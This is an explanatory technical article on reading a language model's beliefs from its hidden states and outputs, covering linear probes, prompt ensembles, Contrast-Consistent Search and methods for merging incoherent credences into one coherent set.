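# Extracting a language model's beliefs by combining many weak readings of its internal states

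## What is being read from a model, and why combine many readings?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to hold conversations. People ask them factual questions, so researchers want to know what a given model takes to be true and whether that can differ from what it writes. Belief extraction is the attempt to find out. It usually produces a credence, which is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

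No single way of putting a number on a model's belief is reliable. Both the model's answers and measurements of its internal state can change with the wording of the question. One response is to combine many imperfect readings into one estimate, using the laws of logic and probability to check the readings or to train the methods that produce them.

### From text to word probabilities

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A stack of layers then revises these lists. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the work of one layer as an addition:

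$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, or activation, which is the list of numbers at one token's position after layer $\ell$. The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward term transforms the list at that position alone. Each layer adds to a running total, so information computed in an early layer can still be present in a much later one. A 40-layer model produces 800 hidden states while processing a 20-token question, and any of them may hold information about the answer.

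Only the last layer's hidden state feeds the output directly. The model multiplies it by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which are positive and add up to one. The model then draws the next token according to these probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes.

A model that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 after the question "Is Oslo in Norway?" does not necessarily have a credence of 0.8 that Oslo is in Norway. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, illustrate this with a biased coin that lands heads more often than tails. A model trained to imitate text learns how often people write "heads", but people do not write about events in proportion to how often they happen. For example, language models have tended to describe bananas as green, presumably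 because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. A model trained to give the best answer should instead put all its probability on "heads", since that guess is right most often. Neither model's probability for "heads" is the coin's chance of landing heads. Probability is also split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads".

Wording can affect scores enough to mislead a benchmark. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on the same text, some in English and some in Spanish translation. On multiple-choice science questions, the English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish one 66.3% when the option with the highest word probability was taken as the answer. When the same two models wrote out their answers freely, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. The gap came from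 how the options were worded. In another test, replacing only the correct option with its highest-scoring paraphrase raised accuracy by about 8 points, and doing the same only for the wrong options lowered it by about 12. Taking the best of several wordings favors whichever options are paraphrased, so those two figures don't measure hidden knowledge, but they show how much a word probability can change while the meaning stays the same.

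### Reading a hidden state with a linear probe

The alternative is to look inside. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns a hidden state into a score. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which stresses that such probes leave the model itself unchanged. The usual formula has two steps, a weighted sum and a sigmoid:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

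The vector $w$ holds one weight for each number in the hidden state $h$, and $b$ is a constant offset. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a sum of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it.

A researcher usually fits a probe by collecting statements with known truth values, running the model on each, storing the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and using logistic regression to adjust $w$ and $b$ so that true statements score high and false ones low. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) calls logistic regression the most common choice and lists others, such as taking $w$ to be the direction from the average false state to the average true one.

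A sigmoid's output is not a credence merely because it lies between 0 and 1. Two common measures of a probe's quality are AUROC and calibration. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the match between probabilities and frequencies. Of all the statements that a well-calibrated probe scores at 0.7, about 70% are true. A probe that gave every true statement 0.52 and every false one 0.51 would have a perfect AUROC and terrible calibration. A high AUROC shows that the information is present in the model's internal states, but not that the model uses it.

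### One question, several answers

*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) shows that a model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt. In one example, BERT, an early Google language model that fills in blanks, was tested on who makes DirectX, a piece of Microsoft software. With the prompt "DirectX is developed by", Intel ranked first by a wide margin. With "DirectX is created by", Microsoft narrowly ranked first, with a log probability of −2.23 against −2.30 for Intel. Someone who used only one of these prompts would get a seemingly clear answer about what BERT "knows", but that answer would depend on which prompt they chose.

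Text placed before the question can do similar damage. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) put a series of wrongly answered questions before each test question. Accuracy held up in most of their models, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. This drop is weak evidence that the model imitated the errors, because Burns and colleagues saw much the same behavior when the preceding answers were correct. The unfamiliar format may have caused it instead.

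In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner example, in which the hidden states change too. They fitted a factuality probe to Google's Gemma 3 using basic yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The probe cleanly separated right answers from wrong ones on new questions. But it scored the wrong answers higher when the questions followed a short exchange in which the user declares that today is opposite day and the model gives two reversed answers. Refitting the probe with opposite-day examples in the training data made it more robust, but after a replayed conversation about machine consciousness, its readings still reversed for questions on that subject. Its readings for general science questions changed little.

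Probes are unstable too. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truthfulness readings from hidden states get worse under superficial changes to the input, across probing methods, model families and datasets. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) describes the same kind of instability in a model's behavior. It uses the term "belief shift" for a change in the distribution of a model's answers or actions when extra text precedes the question.

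Newer models answer more consistently in some respects. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing their meaning. The worst kind of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points on average, and that of GPT-5, with its reasoning set to a minimum, by 5.7. Typos and spacing errors lowered scores more, by 6.5 and 9.3 points. The paraphrase figures may understate the models' sensitivity to wording, since another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer. *Brittlebench* also estimated how much of the variation in correctness came from the form of the prompt rather than the difficulty of the question. The share was over a quarter for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. These are upper limits, because each prompt ran only once, so the shares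 include ordinary randomness.

### Where weak predictors come from

A weak predictor is any single imperfect reading of what a model takes to be true. There is no shortage of them.

Each layer of a model can supply a reading. In two of the models that Burns and colleagues tested, hidden states from the middle of the network gave more accurate readings than those at the end. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the question, and a decoder, which writes the answer. When misleading text came before the question, accuracy from the decoder's hidden states fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, while accuracy from the encoder's did not fall. Readings from layers close to the output seem to share more of the output's mistakes.

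Probes fitted to the same layer can have many different directions, because the weights depend on the fitting method and the training statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a truth direction can catch falsehoods in any domain only if the model's representation of truth is general enough. If it isn't, several directions, each suited to some domains, might catch falsehoods in more domains than one direction could.

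Rephrasing the question is the easiest way to get more readings. Janeiro and colleagues score each answer option under up to six wordings and keep the highest score, reasoning that a model which recognizes a fact in one form knows it. The format of the question can also vary: a yes/no question, a lettered choice, a request for a probability, or a request to check an earlier answer. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of deciding whether a model knows an answer, including word probabilities, stated confidence and a classifier on hidden states. In the worst case, two methods reached the same verdict on 7% of questions, far below the 50% expected from coin flips, so random noise doesn't explain the disagreement. The methods differed greatly in how often they declared an answer unknown, which suggests that much of the conflict comes from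 their different thresholds.

Repeated samples provide more readings, because a model draws its words at random and may answer differently each time. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) lists agreement among samples as a standard measure of confidence, along with word probabilities and stated confidence. But samples from one prompt share any flaw in that prompt. *Illusions of Confidence?* reports that even answers a model gave identically every time could change under mild interference from the context.

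Readings can also come from logically related questions. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, point out that a model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, yet also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The third reading casts doubt on the second. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives a clearer example. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right eight times out of ten when asked whether Deir Huwayt lies south of Qabu Shamsiyah, but only three times out of ten when asked whether Qabu Shamsiyah lies south of Deir Huwayt. The two frequencies of "Yes" should add up to one, but their sum is off by 0.5 whichever place is further south.

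### Two reasons to combine them

The first reason to combine readings is that independent errors partly cancel. Suppose each reading is right 70% of the time and the readings err independently. A majority vote of three is right 78% of the time, and a vote of eleven about 92%. If all eleven always err together, the vote is no better than one reading. Readings from a single model have a lot in common, including the text the model was trained on, so the actual gain is somewhere between these two cases.

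The second is that logical relations between answers can stand in for missing labels. We can see without a map that Gemini's answers about the two places clash. Penalizing such clashes during training therefore provides feedback without an answer key, which matters most for questions where no trustworthy key exists. The feedback is incomplete, because a set of answers with north and south swapped throughout would pass every test of this kind.

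Combining many readings may add little for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a latent belief, a single hidden number, from many of a model's answers about a case and uses it to predict the model's other answers. For the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90% of that predictive performance, but for weak models it was a much poorer summary. This counts against elaborate combinations of a strong model's answers, but the paper measures how well answers predict other answers, not whether they are correct. If all of a model's answers were wrong in the same way, one stated probability would still summarize them very well.

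### From prompt ensembles to internal readings

Jiang and colleagues started from the observation that a failed prompt does not prove ignorance, so any one prompt gives only a lower bound on what a model knows. They tested BERT on 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's religion or a company's headquarters. To get more prompts, they searched Wikipedia for phrases that link known pairs, and they also machine-translated existing prompts into German and back. They then scored each candidate answer $y$ by a weighted sum over prompts:

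$$s(y) = \sum_i w_i \log P_i(y)$$

$P_i(y)$ is the probability of $y$ under prompt $i$, and the weights $w_i$ are learned from separate facts with known answers. Because of the logarithm, a very low probability under one prompt is nearly enough to rule out an answer.

Handwritten prompts had an accuracy of 31.1%. Choosing the best single prompt for each kind of fact raised this to 34.1%, and the weighted combination reached 39.6%. For 52.6% of the facts, at least one prompt produced the right answer, so a better way of combining them could in principle have scored higher, although some of those right answers were surely luck. With simple averaging, two or three of the Wikipedia prompts usually did better than a larger set. When every distinct answer counted equally, accuracy rose less, from 22.8% to 26.6%, which suggests that much of the improvement was on common answers.

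That method needed labels and used only the model's outputs. In 2022, Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which needs no labels and uses the model's hidden states. It trains a probe to assign probabilities to the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question so that they sum to one and are far from 0.5. They trained it on about nine wordings per dataset, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for the models' own answers.

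In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) wrote that because a model's opinions shift with small changes of prompt, one can "ensemble many weak predictors" from its internal state into one prediction. They proposed training a probe for every layer on several logically related statements, each worded several ways. The probes would be trained together so that their credences come close to what a single probability distribution could produce. With 40 layers, three statements and five wordings of each, there would be 600 credences to reconcile. They guess that a model's beliefs, where it has any, arise from a bundle of internal heuristics that sometimes conflict, and that each probe picks up one of them. If the probes agree, one might say the model has a belief. If they disagree, either the model has no belief on that subject or the probes found the wrong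 heuristics. Hess and Levine did not try the scheme on a language model.

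## How can a probe learn to tell true from false without labels?

Hidden states vary along thousands of directions, and an ordinary probe needs labels to identify the one that tracks truth. Burns and colleagues built CCS on the observation that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to a clear-cut question. They expected few properties of a text other than truth to be consistent in this way. Researchers can therefore look, without labels, for a direction along which the two possible answers to each question get opposite scores.

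The search can only succeed if some direction in the hidden states separates true statements from false ones, in which case a probe trained with labels would also do well on the same hidden states. The model must also work out whether a statement is true while processing it, and Burns and colleagues write that it is unclear when models do this.

### From questions to hidden states

CCS starts from contrast pairs, which are two copies of a question with different answers attached. For a film review that reads "I loved this movie", Burns and colleagues asked whether the sentiment was positive or negative, then added "positive" to one copy and "negative" to the other. One of the two texts is true, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The model processes the texts separately, and the researcher stores the hidden state at each text's last token. For a yes-or-no question, $h^+$ is the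 hidden state for the "Yes" text and $h^-$ is the one for the "No" text.

The two states differ in an obvious way that has nothing to do with truth, since one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues average the hidden states of all the "Yes" texts and subtract the average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts:

$$\tilde h_i^+ = h_i^+ - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde h_i^- = h_i^- - \mu^-$$

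Suppose a hidden state were a single number. The ending "Yes" adds 3 to it and the ending "No" subtracts 3, while a true statement adds 1 and a false one subtracts 1. Suppose also that there are four questions, and the right answer is "Yes" for the first two and "No" for the last two. The "Yes" texts then have the values 4, 4, 2 and 2, which average 3, and the "No" texts have −4, −4, −2 and −2, which average −3. Subtracting each group's average leaves 1, 1, −1 and −1 for the "Yes" texts and −1, −1, 1 and 1 for the "No" texts. Every true text is now at 1 and every false text at −1, whichever answer it ends with.

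Now suppose the right answer to all four questions is "Yes". The "Yes" texts are all at 4 and the "No" texts are all at −4, so subtracting each group's average leaves only zeros. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that the method implicitly assumes an even split between the two answers. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires labels. On unbalanced versions of the same data, accuracy dropped considerably once the split reached 20 to 80 for film reviews and about 10 to 90 for a test of whether one passage implies another. Moderate imbalance may therefore do little harm, but the method is poorly suited to questions such as whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic, where nearly every right answer is "No".

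### The two losses

CCS turns each adjusted hidden state into a credence with the usual weighted sum and sigmoid, $p = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h + b)$. The same weights apply to both texts and give $p^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p^-$ for the "No" text. In place of labels, training minimizes the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

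The consistency loss is zero when the two credences sum to one. (It equals twice the squared distance to the nearest coherent pair, meaning a pair that a single probability distribution could produce.) The confidence loss is zero when at least one of the credences is zero. Some examples:

| Credence in "Yes" | Credence in "No" | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
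| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Either loss alone has a useless solution. A probe with all its weights at zero gives every text a credence of 0.5, which makes the consistency loss zero without separating true texts from false ones. A very negative offset $b$ brings the confidence loss close to zero by pushing every credence toward 0, which rates both answers to every question as false. Adding the losses rules out both solutions. A probe that ignores the text then gets its lowest total loss, 0.2, by giving every text a credence of 0.4.

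Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the total. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. The final reading averages the two estimates of how likely "Yes" is:

$$\hat p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^+ + (1 - p^-)\right]$$

Credences of 0.9 and 0.2 give (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still uses this average because it reduces bias from asymmetric phrasing.

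A 2023 follow-up, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured the losses on questions outside the training set. The total was sometimes above 0.2, which is worse than the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4, because the probe often gave both answers credences near 1 or both near 0. Accuracy stayed high anyway, helped by the way CCS averages the credence in "Yes" with one minus the credence in "No". If the credences are 0.95 for "Yes" and 0.8 for "No", the average of 0.95 and 0.2 is 0.575, so the probe still answers "Yes". The accuracy of CCS is therefore not evidence that its credences are coherent, let alone calibrated.

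The losses also work somewhat differently from how Burns and colleagues explained them. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with one loss removed at a time. They used five datasets on which CCS reaches 87% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss, but was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss. The probes couldn't mark everything false, because they had no offset $b$ and the hidden states were centered on zero. Accuracy with the consistency loss alone stayed poor even when Schouten and Bloem blocked the all-0.5 solution by other means.

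Schouten and Bloem explain that a probe can be consistent for a trivial reason. If the hidden states barely vary along some direction, every credence along it is close to 0.5 and every pair sums to about one, whatever the direction represents. The confidence loss favors directions with a lot of variation, where opposite scores are harder to get by accident. They argue that one should look for a direction that is consistent relative to how much the states vary along it, and they solve for it with a formula instead of by trial and error. This method matched CCS where CCS was reliable. Elsewhere, its accuracy was between those of the best and worst CCS runs. On one dataset of sentence pairs, CCS's accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% depending on the random starting weights.

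Neither loss mentions truth, and *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) shows that CCS can find other features instead.

### Which side is "true"?

CCS training sorts answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is correct. Reversing the sign of every weight and of the offset turns each credence $p$ into $1 - p$, so for any probe that gets every question right, there is another that gets every question wrong and fits the training objective equally well. In the last two rows of the table, for example, the credences are swapped and the losses are identical. (When the credences don't sum to exactly one, the confidence loss of the two probes differs slightly, but the difference depends on whether the sum is above or below one, not on which answers are right.)

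Burns and colleagues dealt with this by scoring the probe both ways on each test set and reporting the higher accuracy, which takes one bit of information from the test labels. Later work also uses labels to choose the probe's direction. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) flip the probe if its AUROC on labelled validation questions is below 0.5, and they call CCS "largely unsupervised". *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) also uses the direction with the higher AUROC.

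That one bit changes what counts as a good score. The 2023 follow-up applied the same rule to untrained probes with random weights, and they averaged 75% on some easy datasets. Flipping a coin on 400 questions and taking the better of the two labelings would average only about 52%, so many directions in the hidden states must carry some information about the answer on these datasets. The post therefore recommends comparing CCS with random probes instead of with 50%. A member of the CCS team replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes do this well on most models and datasets.

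Burns and colleagues also describe a way to tell which group is true without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Oslo is in Norway" in one group and "Oslo is in Sweden" in the other. If the grouping is right, exactly one of them is true, so joining them with "and" must give a false statement. Whichever group that statement falls into is the false one. Joining them with "or" should give a true statement, which provides a second check. This works because "and" and "or", unlike negation, do not treat true and false symmetrically. The method requires the model to evaluate compound statements and the probe to classify them correctly, and Burns and colleagues offered it only in principle. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) used conjunctions in a similar way to make CCS fully unsupervised.

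The direction may need to be settled more than once. Lampinen and colleagues found that CCS usually beat chance on questions asked with no prior conversation, but usually did worse than chance on questions related to a long preceding conversation. A result below chance means the probe still separated the answers to some extent, but with the two sides swapped.

### A simpler way to find the direction

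Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no logical losses. It takes the difference between the two adjusted hidden states of each pair, $\tilde h_i^+ - \tilde h_i^-$, and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the top principal component. Questions that fall on one side of zero get one answer, and the rest get the other. In the earlier example with four questions, the differences are 2, 2, −2 and −2. Subtracting cancels whatever the two texts have in common, so if the pairs differ mainly in truth, the largest remaining variation should come from truth.

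This variant reached an average accuracy of 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models, explained why the two methods are so close. If $A$ and $B$ are the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction, then

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

The differences vary a lot when the scores are spread out, which resembles confidence, and when a high score for one text goes with a low score for the other, which resembles consistency. The variant therefore favors roughly the same properties as the two CCS losses, and the sign of the direction it finds is also arbitrary. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs, and little from the exact training objective.

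The variant is more fragile, though. In a second test, Schouten and Bloem read the hidden state at the full stop after the answer rather than at the answer itself. On three of their nine datasets, the top component then scored between 51% and 56%, while CCS typically scored between 92% and 98%. A direction related to truth was still present, but it was the second or fourth component in order of variation, and picking the right component requires labels.

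### The 2022 experiment

Burns and colleagues tested six models, all older than ChatGPT, on ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, sorting news by topic, choosing the likelier ending of a story, and answering yes/no questions about a passage. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained the probe on 60% of them without labels, and tested it on the rest.

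They compared CCS with the models' own answers. Since models often lean toward one answer regardless of the question, they shifted the threshold until each answer came out half the time, which raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. (This "calibration" only balances the answers, unlike calibration in the usual sense.) A probe trained with labels served as a ceiling. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

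| Model | Calibrated answers | CCS | Top component | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |

The mean excludes T0 because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. CCS's four-point lead is too large to be sampling noise across 3,800 test questions, but it depends heavily on T5. Without T5, the lead shrinks to about two points, and on RoBERTa, CCS did worse than the model's own answers. CCS more consistently reduced the spread in accuracy across wordings, doing so in five of the six models. The labelled probe scored 12.5 points higher than CCS, which shows that the hidden states held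 a good deal of usable information that CCS did not find.

In the best-known result, adding wrongly answered questions to the start of prompts made UnifiedQA's own answers worse, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The other models don't show the same contrast, and on DeBERTa the added text lowered CCS's accuracy by 3.1 points and that of the model's answers by only 0.8. Since UnifiedQA's drop may not come from imitation, the test shows that CCS can stay accurate when a model's outputs get worse, but not that it can find the truth when a model is imitating falsehoods.

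A version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in blanks provides better evidence that CCS does more than copy the output. Burns and colleagues placed the answer in the middle of the text and read the hidden state at the end, where the model's word probabilities should reveal little. On Amazon reviews, CCS was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the word probabilities. But this was one easy task, and it concerns the tone of a review more than any fact about the world.

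They also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. That would be hard to explain if each probe had found a quirk of its own training data. But the probes could still be detecting a shared property other than truth, such as which answer people would usually give.

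### How far CCS is an ensemble

CCS combines readings in two limited ways. It trains the probe on all the wordings of a dataset together, which favors weights that work across them, and it averages the credences from the two members of each pair. But it produces only one direction at one layer and discards nine of its ten training runs. It also doesn't combine answers across wordings. The 71.2% is the average accuracy of single wordings, so it includes no benefit from errors that cancel between them. When EleutherAI later evaluated similar probes, it averaged the scores over paraphrases and reported that combining readings this way, including taking the difference within each pair, had a large effect on performance.

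When Burns and colleagues pooled all ten datasets to train a single probe, average accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, to 71.5%, although for T0 it rose from 77.6% to 84.8%.

Combining several directions might help more, since CCS leaves many good ones unused. The 2023 follow-up ran CCS repeatedly on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, the first probe was right 92% of the time and the second 91%, and accuracy had fallen only slightly after twenty. But these probes are less independent than the right angles suggest. When the follow-up removed one direction from the hidden states, the line from the average false statement to the average true one, both CCS and probes trained with labels did no better than chance. Each of the twenty probes must therefore pick up part of this same difference, mixed with other variation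 that may or may not be unique to it. Averaging them would help only if they make mistakes on different questions, which the follow-up did not measure.

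## How are conflicting credences merged into one coherent set?

CCS merges two credences at a time, one in "Yes" and one in "No", by averaging them. Averaging is not enough when there are more statements. If every probe gives "it will be warm and rainy" a higher credence than "it will be rainy", the average does too, even though it can't be warm and rainy without being rainy. The usual remedy is to replace the readings with the closest coherent set of credences. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson et al. (2001) proposed this for people's probability estimates, and Hess and Levine built a general version with language models in mind.

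### Coherence and possible worlds

Take three statements about tomorrow: "it will be warm", "it will be rainy" and "it will be warm and rainy". Their truth values can combine in only four ways, one for each possible world. In the table, 1 stands for true and 0 for false:

| World | Warm | Rainy | Warm and rainy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and rainy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warm and dry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold and rainy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
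| Cold and dry | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A set of credences is coherent if the worlds can be given probabilities such that the credence in each statement equals the total probability of the worlds where it is true. If the four worlds have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the credence in "warm" is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, the credence in "rainy" is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the credence in "warm and rainy" is 0.2.

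Every coherent set is therefore a weighted average of the table's rows. If we treat each row as a point in three-dimensional space, the weighted averages fill a tetrahedron with the four worlds at its corners. The tetrahedron is convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. With more statements, the shape (called a polytope) has more dimensions, but it is still convex and its corners are still the worlds.

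The four flat faces of the tetrahedron correspond to four inequalities:

- P(warm and rainy) ≥ 0
- P(warm) ≥ P(warm and rainy)
- P(rainy) ≥ P(warm and rainy)
- P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) ≤ 1

Each of them means that one of the worlds can't have a negative probability. In the last one, the left side is the probability that it will be warm or rainy or both, so 1 minus that is the probability of a cold, dry day.

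### Finding the nearest coherent set

Suppose three probes assign credences of 0.7 to "warm", 0.6 to "rainy" and 0.2 to "warm and rainy". Then 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1, which breaks the last inequality by 0.1 and implies a probability of −0.1 for a cold, dry day.

The nearest coherent set by squared distance splits the correction evenly. It lowers the first two credences by a third of 0.1 and raises the last by the same amount, which gives about 0.667, 0.567 and 0.233. All three credences move because we can't tell from logic alone which one is wrong. The 0.2 may have been the only error, and should have been 0.3.

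The repaired credences also give a cold, dry day a probability of exactly zero. This is because the point in a solid closest to a point outside it is always on the surface, and everywhere on the surface of this tetrahedron at least one world has probability zero. None of the readings was that extreme, so the zero is a product of the method and shouldn't be taken literally.

Hess and Levine generalize this procedure. They choose a dissimilarity function $\ell(p, q)$, which measures how far a candidate credence $p$ is from a reading $q$, and add it up over all the readings. They then search the coherent sets for the one with the lowest total:

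$$L^*(q) = \min_{p \text{ coherent}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(p_i, q_i)$$

The coherent set closest to the readings, $p^*$, is the combined prediction, and its distance from them, $L^*$, is the incoherence score. The score is zero only when the readings were already coherent. With squared distance, the score in the weather example is 3 × (0.1/3)², or about 0.0033. For a contrast pair, minimizing squared distance gives the same average that CCS uses as its final reading.

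The same statement can appear in the list many times, once for each layer, probe or wording. Coherence requires all its copies to have the same merged credence, so a single calculation both averages the repeated readings and makes the credences in different statements consistent. The incoherence score therefore combines disagreement among readings of the same statement with inconsistency between different statements. For example, readings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for one statement produce a positive score even if that statement is logically unrelated to every other.

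Hess and Levine prove that, under fairly mild conditions, exactly one coherent set is closest to the readings. The dissimilarity must be zero only when $p = q$ and strictly convex in $p$, so that its graph curves upward with no straight stretches. To guarantee a minimum, it must also be lower semi-continuous, which means that its value at a point never exceeds the values it approaches nearby. At least one coherent set must be at a finite distance from the readings.

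A strictly convex distance rules out ties for the closest coherent set. If two coherent sets were equally close, the point halfway between them would also be coherent, and it would be closer than either. Absolute distance is not strictly convex and can produce ties. For readings of 0.1 and 0.5 for the same event, every value in between has a total absolute distance of 0.4 from the two readings.

The result covers only the credences in the listed statements, not the probabilities of the worlds. If the list contains just "warm" and "rainy", each with a credence of 0.5, the probability that a day is both could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

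### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Squared distance is only one option. In 2010, Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari, in *Correction of incoherent conditional probability assessments*, studied a discrepancy measure for such repairs, which Hess and Levine identify as the binary Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$f(p, q) = p\,[\ln p - \ln q] + (1-p)\,[\ln(1-p) - \ln(1-q)]$$

If we measure surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that someone gave to what happened, $f$ is the extra surprise that a person with credence $q$ should expect when the true probability is $p$. Hess and Levine compare it with its transpose, $f^\circ(p,q) = f(q,p)$, in which the merged credence and the reading trade places. Two of their examples show the difference:

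| Readings | Merged with binary KL | Merged with the transpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for one event | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99 for three events, exactly one of which happens | 0.01, 0.11 and 0.89 | 0.04, 0.30 and 0.66 |

For repeated readings of one event, the transpose gives the plain average. Binary KL averages the log-odds instead, where the log-odds of $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The log-odds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 are −2.20, −0.85 and 0. Their average is −1.01, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27.

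The gap is much wider when a reading is extreme. Readings of 0.5 and 0.001 have a plain average of 0.25, but averaging their log-odds gives 0.03. On the log-odds scale, the step from 0.001 to 0.01 is larger than the step from 0.1 to 0.5, so a reading near 0 or 1 pulls the merged value strongly toward it. When the readings are moderate and only slightly incoherent, the choice matters little. In the weather example, binary KL gives 0.666, 0.561 and 0.227, close to the result for squared distance.

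Hess and Levine recommend the transpose for combining independent sources. Suppose three observers each watch ten independent trials and see an event happen once, three times and five times, so they report 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Together they saw it 9 times in 30 trials, so 0.30 is the probability that makes their observations most likely. If the observers watched different numbers of trials, each observer's term in the sum should have a weight equal to the number of trials that observer watched. Hess and Levine prove that the same holds when the observers watch different, logically related events.

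They recommend binary KL for someone who has to submit several forecasts, knows their opinions may be incoherent, and will be scored with a logarithmic rule. In that case, the repaired forecasts are certain to get a better total score, as explained below.

Readings from a language model don't fit either case neatly. Probes at different layers are not independent, because they all read the same computation on the same text. Averaging log-odds gives the most influence to the most extreme readings, and a probe's sigmoid can output 0.001 because of poor calibration rather than strong evidence. Without labelled data to test on, there is little basis for preferring one method to the other.

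### Sure losses and guaranteed improvements

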